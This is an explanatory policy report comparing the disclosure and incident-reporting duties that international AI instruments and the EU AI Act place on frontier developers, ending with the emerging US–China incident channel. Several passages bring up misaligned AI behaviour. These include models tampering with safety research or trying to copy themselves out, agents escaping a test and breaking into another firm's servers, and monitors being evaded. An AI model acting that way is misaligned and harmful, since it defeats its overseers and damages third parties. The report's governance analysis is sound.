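# Industry positions on disclosure and information-sharing duties in international AI agreements

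## What companies can be asked to disclose, to whom, and by what legal route

Disclosure duties in international AI agreements require companies that build advanced AI systems to share information about them, such as how a company tests a model, what the tests found, what has gone wrong, and how much computing power went into the model. These duties can appear in treaties, trade agreements, political commitments that companies or states sign, codes that international bodies run, and European Union law where it binds developers based outside the EU. A company may meet a duty by publishing the information (public disclosure) or by giving it to a government or other official body that must protect it (confidential reporting). Developers also share information with one another, usually under a contract (inter-company exchange). Companies disagree about which information should go through which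 channel and who should be able to require them to share it.

The duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the group changes with the technology. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a frontier model as one that performs a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at that summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. The UK government's list of signatories includes OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Signing does not prove that a company trains frontier models, but the list roughly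 indicates how many jurisdictions an agreement would have to reach.

Governments want information from AI developers because only the developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this imbalance as an obstacle to policy that would remain even if the scientific gaps closed. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalled that states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With earlier notice, he argued, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could schedule their evaluators, and other agencies could prepare for cyberattacks, crime or job losses.

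Outsiders know least about the models that AI developers use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) described companies using highly capable models to write code, generate training data and do AI research, with limited external oversight. If such a model were misaligned, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, it could tamper with safety research or poison its successor's training data.

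Regulators in other industries routinely see confidential company information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites drug-factory inspections, tax authorities' access to accounts and antitrust subpoenas, and points out that in those fields the right to information followed from duties lawmakers had already set for firms. For AI, lawmakers have not settled what firms must do, so governments ask for information partly to find out what the rule should be. That makes it hard to say when they have asked for enough.

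### The kinds of information

Seven kinds come up repeatedly, here roughly from the least sensitive to the most.

| Information | Example | Why a company might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and what it will do when it finds them | The level of risk at which the company would refuse to deploy a model | Critics can hold the company to the text |
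| Evaluation results | A model's score on a test of AI research skills | Competitors learn how far along the next model is |
| Incident report | A notice that a model in internal use tried to copy itself out of the company's systems | Damage to reputation; others may learn how to repeat the failure |
| Training compute and data | Whether the training data include biological sequences | Competitors can estimate costs; copyright holders may sue |
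| Security measures | Which employees can reach the model weights, and through what checks | Thieves learn where to look |
| Algorithms and code | The instructions that tell a web crawler which pages to collect | Competitors can copy the method |
| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The file itself | Whoever holds it can run the model |

The order is only approximate, because the level of detail matters as much as the kind of information. In Belfield's example, a company can tell the public that its data centre is secure enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government where it stands on the five-level security scale devised by RAND, a US research institute, and what physical and personnel checks it runs. Charnock and colleagues made a similar distinction between safety measures. They argued that describing how a company trains a model to behave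 well generally gives little away, whereas describing a particular monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers some counterevidence from computer security, where experience suggests that keeping a system's workings secret protects it poorly and that coordinated disclosure of flaws makes it safer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because coordinated disclosure usually means first telling the people who can fix the flaw.

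Disclosing compute figures carries an unusual risk, because competitors who learn that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research may feel they have to follow. Charnock and colleagues suggested giving coarse summaries to the public and raw numbers to regulators or to third parties under a confidentiality agreement. When information is only temporarily sensitive, such as how an internal model relates to the products on sale, they would tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay.

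Belfield's list covers the period before a large training run starts. It has eight items:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training);
- a description of the training data;
- the expected capability and risk level;
- the plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and capacity of the computing cluster;
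- the security measures;
- the teams that will test the model, with their resources and the time they will have.

A government can check several of these disclosures against one another. Scaling laws, which describe how performance varies with computing power and data, imply that a training run's reported duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent. If they are not, the government has grounds to ask the company why.

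Belfield thought providing this information would be a small burden, since a company planning such an expensive project already has all eight items. The commercial effects are harder to judge. For five of the items (dates, compute, data, expected capability and the cluster), he named a drawback for the company and a benefit to society but did not say which was greater. The question may eventually become moot for the cluster, because its location and purpose will be hard to hide whatever the company decides. Belfield argued that a one-gigawatt site makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, and that satellite images can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant.

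### The recipients

A company can disclose information to the public, its own government, a foreign government, an international body or another company. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives an untrained person real help with one step of producing a dangerous virus, and that a certain way of asking gets past the model's filters. Announcing only that the model has crossed the company's threshold for biological risk does little harm and lets customers and health authorities take precautions, but publishing the transcripts would give an attacker both the help and the way to obtain it.

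The company's own government needs the same transcripts so that its testers can reproduce the failure and help fix it. Government testers have already helped companies address other weaknesses in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues recounted that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful content. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

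An allied government could use the transcripts to warn its own laboratories, but a state with a weapons programme would learn from them which model is worth stealing. An international body answers to many states, so the transcripts' safety there depends on its rules about who may read them. Another developer has a good reason to want the warning, since its own model may fail in the same way, but it would also learn how capable a competitor's unreleased model is.

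Competition law further complicates exchange between companies. Release dates and cost structures can count as sensitive commercial information. Belfield noted that disclosing such information to the public or a government should raise no antitrust concern, but disclosing it privately to a few selected competitors may. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government.

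The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) already requires different disclosures about general-purpose models for different recipients. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, identified three tiers. Regulators can request technical documentation. Firms that build on a model receive what they need to integrate it lawfully. The public receives a summary of the training content, which is meant to be comprehensive without technical detail.

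### Trade secrets

A company's legal protection for information it discloses also depends on who receives it. Under the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property treaty, information qualifies for protection if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. EU law applies the same conditions. A patent protects its owner even against someone who invents the same thing independently, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains, but the owner has to disclose the invention to get one. Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. Publishing a trade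 secret therefore ends its protection, but reporting it confidentially to a body that must keep it secret does not.

Much of what developers call secret may not qualify as a trade secret. Margoni and King doubted that huge collections of public web pages qualify, because they are too diffuse and anyone in the field could gather them; the method for choosing the pages is a better candidate. Such claims are also hard to check. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies without examining the code, and disclosing the code could end its secrecy, so most companies simply assert that their software is a trade secret.

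A company's duty to report applies even to valid trade secrets. On Margoni and King's reading of the AI Act, the company must still hand over what the law requires, and confidentiality restricts what authorities may pass on. TRIPS has a special rule for data that companies submit to governments for market approval, but it covers only pharmaceuticals and agricultural chemicals. AI test results therefore receive only the general protection for undisclosed information, plus whatever the applicable national or EU law adds.

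### How an agreement reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it and reaches private companies only through a further step, usually a national law that puts the duty on companies within each state's jurisdiction. The duty is then "binding" in the sense that a regulator or court can punish a company that ignores it. If a government fails to pass the law, the other parties have a complaint against that government but normally no claim against the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs such national rules with international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and eventually obtain approval.

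A state can also make disclosure a condition of selling in its market, though what it promises when it collects the information can limit what it may do with it later. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the US Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and it sued over a statute that let the agency use and release the data. The Supreme Court agreed that such data could be property under the Constitution. But it found that using or releasing data submitted after the statute's 1978 amendments took effect was not a taking of property, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to seek registration anyway. Using or releasing trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978 could be a taking, because the statute of that period expressly promised confidentiality and the company could reasonably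 rely on it.

The legal scholar Kapczynski has argued more broadly that states may make market access conditional on disclosing corporate secrets whenever the information helps to show what a product is. Such a requirement binds only companies that choose to enter the market. Some trade agreements limit this route through source-code clauses, which bar governments from demanding a foreign company's code or algorithms as a condition of entry.

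EU law also matters internationally because it governs access to the EU market, although it is not a treaty with the United States or China, where many frontier developers have their headquarters. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (*Article 2*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to source code, model weights and everything the provider's own employees can access, where an evaluation requires it. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can fine a provider, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model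 goes on the market, but once it is on the market, the provider's duties include publishing a summary of the content used to train it.

Finally, a company can sign a commitment itself. At Seoul, the states and the companies signed separate texts. The leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was the work of ten countries and the EU. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates was among them, yet a company from each signed the company text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Those commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks its reputation and, unless some other law applies, no penalty. (A contract between two companies, or between a company and an outside tester, is firmer, because the injured party can sue.)

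The Seoul wording also leaves room for judgment. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would create danger or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". There is no outside arbiter, so each company decides what is disproportionate and what is appropriate. Developers' own frameworks can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the company "aims" to tell government authorities when a model reaches a dangerous capability level that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The information it shares "may" include evaluation results and mitigation plans. The assessors wanted more precise language before they would give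 the framework a higher score.

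## Disclosure duties in international instruments already adopted

Since October 2023, governments have put in place six arrangements that affect what frontier developers disclose: the Bletchley testing arrangement, the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a network of government testing institutes, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice. Only the EU's rules currently let a public authority fine a frontier developer for withholding information. The rest depend on companies' concern for their reputations or on national laws that may follow.

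### The Bletchley testing arrangement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's record of a meeting at Bletchley Park, England, on 2 November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met industry leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined the wider summit's declaration the day before but did not take part in this session.

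The participants agreed that developers and governments share responsibility for testing. Developers would devise and run safety tests "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures". Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also examine frontier models, before and after deployment, for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. Each government would be responsible, under its own laws, for the models developed in its country, and would share the outcomes with other countries where the company planned to deploy the model, if it could do so safely and appropriately.

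Information would therefore pass from the company to its home government, and from there to the governments of its export markets. But the statement does not oblige companies to hand over models or test results, sets no date for doing so, and includes no penalty for refusing. It also has no exception for trade secrets, and hardly needs one, since companies that take part voluntarily can negotiate their own terms. The most concrete result was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched at the summit and told to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

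### The Seoul commitments

Six months later, companies made more specific promises in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each signatory undertook to publish, by the next summit in France in February 2025, a safety framework focused on severe risks. By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the original sixteen on the list it publishes with the commitments.

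The framework is the only disclosure with a deadline. In it, the company has to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it arrived at them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also has to describe what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard brings the risk back down, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. A company may change its approach, but it has to announce the change publicly and give its reasons.

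In Commitment VII, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* call for transparency except where it "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to an extent out of proportion to the public benefit. This could mean that a company must weigh both risk and commercial sensitivity against the public benefit, or that the weighing applies only to commercial information and any increase in risk justifies withholding information. The second reading gives companies far more room to withhold, because almost any detail about a dangerous capability increases risk a little.

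Companies promise that they "will" be transparent with the public, but they only "should" tell their home governments what they withhold from the public, which is a weaker commitment. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Zhipu.ai would tell the Chinese government and Mistral AI would tell the French government. The text does not provide for the two governments to share this information with each other.

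The commitments are similarly loose about governments' role in setting the thresholds. When it announced them, the UK government said developers would take input from governments and AI safety institutes, but the text calls for input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". Under Commitment VIII, companies should explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models' risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

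The commitments do not require companies to report incidents. Companies agree to "work toward information sharing" and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, but those reports go to the company. A developer that discovered a serious failure itself could keep it from the public and still argue that it had complied, provided it judged disclosure risky and told its government whatever it thought appropriate.

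### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reporting framework

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. One of its eleven actions is for developers to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. Another is for them to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia, while safeguarding intellectual property.

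At first the G7 had no regular way to see whether anyone followed the code, so it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to create one. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the resulting questionnaire opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports that year. The questionnaire's seven themes cover all eleven of the code's actions, from risk evaluation and security to incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The G7 has also sought support from governments outside the group. Brookings, a US research institute, counted 57 countries and one region in the code's Friends Group.

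The OECD publishes every report under the framework in full, so it says organisations must leave out anything confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive. Companies therefore do not have to weigh a secret against the public interest before omitting it, as they do under the Seoul text. However, the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* did let the OECD ask for further supporting information that it would not publish.

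Those rules require participants to file at least once every twelve months, answer every question, and attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD's staff check that the filer comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered everything, and that the links work, but not that the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for missing the yearly report, ignoring a follow-up request, giving false information, or acting inconsistently with its report. The last ground could matter because it turns a company's description of its own conduct into something like a promise. But since the staff do not verify the answers, an employee, journalist or competitor would have to expose any discrepancy.

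Version 2.0 opened on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate questions for model developers and for companies that build applications or only use AI. It also covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each applies it. The OECD (2026) aimed the revision particularly at small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations pledged to file.

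Participation has been broad, though many of the participants are far from the frontier. By the end of November, the OECD's list showed 35 reports for 2026, in addition to the 25 from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies that have filed under both versions. The others include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Amazon filed in October 2025 and pledged to use the new version, as did Mistral AI, but neither had a version 2.0 report on the list by the end of November 2026. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Reports can also take a while to become public. All 31 reports from the second and third quarters of 2026 are listed as published on 2 October.

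OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a fair example of the responses to the first questionnaire. It is specific about testing. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its flaws. They came from 29 countries and between them spoke 45 languages. The company named two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, and voluntary agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes from August 2024. It also said that outside auditors review its security at least once a year, and that only staff whose roles require it can access unreleased model weights.

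The answers on incidents and training data are much less detailed. OpenAI described its training data only in general terms, citing trade secrets as a reason. It said it shares information about incidents "when appropriate" by contacting customers or partners directly, making legally required disclosures, and posting publicly about incidents with a broader impact. It did not say which authority it would tell, how quickly, or what counts as a broader impact.

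The questions are partly at fault, because a company can answer them fully and truthfully without revealing any incident. The form in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks and allows only "yes" or "no". OpenAI answered yes. Other questions ask how the company shares information about incidents, but no question required OpenAI to say whether any had happened. The framework is therefore useful for comparing procedures but a poor source for finding out what has gone wrong.

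Companies that already comply with EU law should find the new version easy to complete. OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the version 2.0 questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those align with them strongly or partially. This means a little under half of all the questions align to some degree. Even for those questions, the EU's regulator can see the evidence behind an answer, whereas the OECD's readers see only what the company is willing to publish.

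### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is the only multilateral treaty among the six arrangements. At least 17 parties have signed it, including the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, Israel and Switzerland.

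The convention's terms do not yet bind its signatories. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In mid-2026 it apparently still lacked the required ratifications, so no company had duties under it.

Once the convention is in force, each party will have to apply it to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party formally declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. The treaty does not list those measures, so one country could pass a disclosure law with penalties while another pointed to existing laws and voluntary commitments, and both could claim to comply. The Center for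 AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, has urged governments to commit to covering the private sector in full.

Even a party that chose full coverage would have duties quite different from those in the Seoul text. The convention focuses on people whose rights an AI system may affect. Parties must ensure that these people can learn enough about the system to challenge a decision, that authorised bodies can obtain the relevant documentation, and that someone assesses the risks to human rights and democracy. The convention sets no timetable for reporting incidents and does not require anyone to submit a frontier model's test results. It leaves the protection of trade secrets to national law. It does not cover national security activities, or research on systems that are not yet in use unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

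States report to the Conference of the Parties, the convention's oversight body. A company that withheld information would answer to its national regulator, if its government had given one the power to request that information.

### The network of testing institutes

The ten countries and the EU that took part in the Bletchley testing session also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The statement led to a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

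The network imposes no duties on companies. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Individual institutes get information about unreleased models through separate agreements with developers, such as those OpenAI reported with the American and British institutes. Each agreement, along with national law, determines what the institute may see and whom it may tell.

At Bletchley, governments said they would share test results with the countries where a model was going on sale. The network is an obvious place to do this, but if the British institute has promised a developer confidentiality, it cannot pass the results to Singapore just because both belong to the network. Members without a large developer at home, or an agreement with one abroad, depend on what the others are free to share.

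### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU places more duties on providers of models trained with more compute. Under the Commission's guidance, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP will usually count as general-purpose. Its provider must make the disclosures described earlier to regulators, downstream firms and the public, and must also have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

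The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the higher threshold or the provider learns that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not specify in detail how to do these things.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate their compliance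 in some other way.

For the most capable models, the main disclosure is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company submits to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company describes the model and its behavior in the report, and explains how it identified and reduced the risks and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security auditors.

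The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. It may redact the report only where national security law requires, not for commercial reasons. The AI Office also receives the company's safety framework.

Signatories disclose much less to the public. They publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is no riskier than comparable ones already on the market. Firms that build on a model can learn more than the public, because signatories have to answer their justified requests for further information within 14 days.

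Incident reports have shorter deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

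The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. So a company with poor monitoring may have longer to report than one that notices at once. The company reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

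The Act includes safeguards for companies that disclose information through this confidential channel. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could in principle warn a foreign institute about a dangerous model under such an arrangement, though the Act does not oblige it to.

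Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties on general-purpose models. It can begin with a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent. If the information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, with the access to code and weights that its 2026 implementing regulation allows. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

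Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A worked case: agents enter another firm's systems

Suppose an American developer internally tests its agents' hacking skills against practice targets. On 1 June, some of the agents escape the test environment, use a stolen password to enter a French software firm's servers, and copy files. The developer's engineers find the logs on 10 June. The developer has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, files Hiroshima reports, and already sells the underlying model in Europe.

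| Instrument | Whom the developer must tell | What | By when | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley arrangement | Nobody | Nothing | No date | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | Its home government, "as appropriate" | Details it withholds from the public about how it applied its safety framework | No date | Damage to its reputation |
| Hiroshima code and OECD framework | The public, through its next report | How it generally handles incidents | Within 12 months of its last report | The OECD may delist it if its conduct contradicts its report |
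| Council of Europe convention | Nobody directly | Whatever a party's national law requires | Set by national law | Set by national law |
| Network of institutes | Nobody, unless it has a separate agreement with an institute | Whatever that agreement covers | Set by the agreement | Set by the agreement |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | What happened, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the likely cause and the response | 15 June, then updates and a final report | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it breached the Act |

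The EU date depends on the intrusion counting as a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems likely because the code expressly includes cyberattacks. If the developer files on 15 June and the incident is still open, its first update is due by 13 July. If it resolves the incident on 31 July, the final report is due by 29 September.

None of the six instruments requires the developer to tell the French firm that the developer's agents entered its servers. Other laws may require this, for instance if the files contained personal data, and a sensible developer would tell the firm anyway. But under these instruments alone, the firm would depend on an authority to pass on the warning.

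The American government's position is only slightly better. Under the Seoul text, developers should give it the details if they consider that appropriate. The AI Office in Brussels can hold developers to a deadline and fine them, so a foreign regulator may well get the details before the American government does.

Even the EU duty would be less certain if the developer had never released the model, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The developer would still have promised to report, since signatories to the code commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. But the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, and a lawyer could argue that breaking the promise alone is not enough to justify a fine.

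A developer that had not signed the code could also dispute whether the event qualified. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cyberattacks, though copying files from a software firm might fall under one of those headings, depending on what the files were.

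An article in The Next Web discusses a dormant wiki that AI agents had filled with posts, and finds that the episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI had pointed out the same gap for misaligned behaviour that causes neither a security incident nor measurable damage. Such an episode may reveal more about a model than an ordinary break-in does, if it shows the agents pursuing something nobody asked for. On this reading of the code, a provider could keep it from the AI Office without missing a deadline.

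## Proposed treaties and the US–China incident channel

Under existing arrangements, a foreign victim, such as the French software firm in the last example, depends on some authority to pass on a warning. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though so far it places no duties on companies. Britain wants a G20 agreement in 2027 under which developers would report incidents and let outsiders assess them. The most restrictive proposal is a draft treaty by American researchers, not yet adopted by any state, that would ban frontier training and put most AI chips under international monitoring.

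### The US–China channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out US controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that he and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he also said the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers. He suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks.

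Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). On 26 September, however, both governments said they would establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House expected the wider dialogue to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

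In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and keep human judgment in command of the technology.

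Exchanging best practices would require much less of companies than exchanging results. For example, the two governments could compare how they test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen without naming a model or revealing its score. They would still have to limit the detail they share, because a full set of test questions could show an attacker which steps matter, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass.

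Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

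Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had previously insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

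On military AI, Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's foreign ministry mentioned only human control in general, and no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The difference between the US and Chinese accounts is a reason for caution about the incident channel too, since most public information about it comes from Bessent's speeches and interviews.

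The Shenzhen meeting therefore changed the American tone more than it changed the incident channel. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

### What an alert would involve

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one. Trump's and Bessent's remarks after the meeting answered none of these questions.

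If an American developer's agents escaped a test, entered a Chinese university's servers and copied some files, American officials might regard this as a minor intrusion that the developer had already stopped. Chinese officials might consider any entry into a state university's network serious, particularly if the university does defence research. Without an agreed threshold for disclosure, the American government would have to guess whether China would see its silence as concealment.

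Near misses are harder still, because if the agents had tried and failed to enter the servers, China would have suffered no harm and might never have heard about the attempt. Yet a warning could help Chinese developers check their own agents for the same behaviour. A threshold based only on damage would exclude many of the incidents from which other developers could learn most.

Who staffs the channel affects what the recipient can do with a warning. A diplomat could reach senior officials quickly but would need an engineer to work out which network traffic to block. A technical institute could ask better questions, but its agreements with developers might restrict what it can tell a foreign government. The channel would probably combine the two, which would require deciding in advance who can approve the release of a company's information at short notice.

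Companies would probably worry most about follow-up disclosures. A message that an American model has entered Chinese systems and that its developer has shut it down reveals little. But to find out whether the model left anything behind, the Chinese side would need to know how it got in, which accounts it used and perhaps what tools the developer had given it. The same details could help a hostile government or a competitor copy the attack. The two governments have not said whether the recipient could ask for such details, pass them to its own companies or use them for intelligence purposes.

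### Where the information would come from

EconoTimes reported that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government can do that only if it knows about the incident, and often only the developer will know. This supports the argument that neither government yet receives the information it would have to send.

Existing international instruments do not require American developers to report incidents to the US government. Unless domestic law does, the government's ability to keep a promise of prompt warnings could depend on companies reporting voluntarily.

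The case is somewhat weaker for China, whose government can put heavy pressure on companies in its jurisdiction to hand over information. But that pressure helps only if officials know there is something to ask about. A Chinese developer that found a failure in an internal model could have the same reasons as an American one to fix it quietly.

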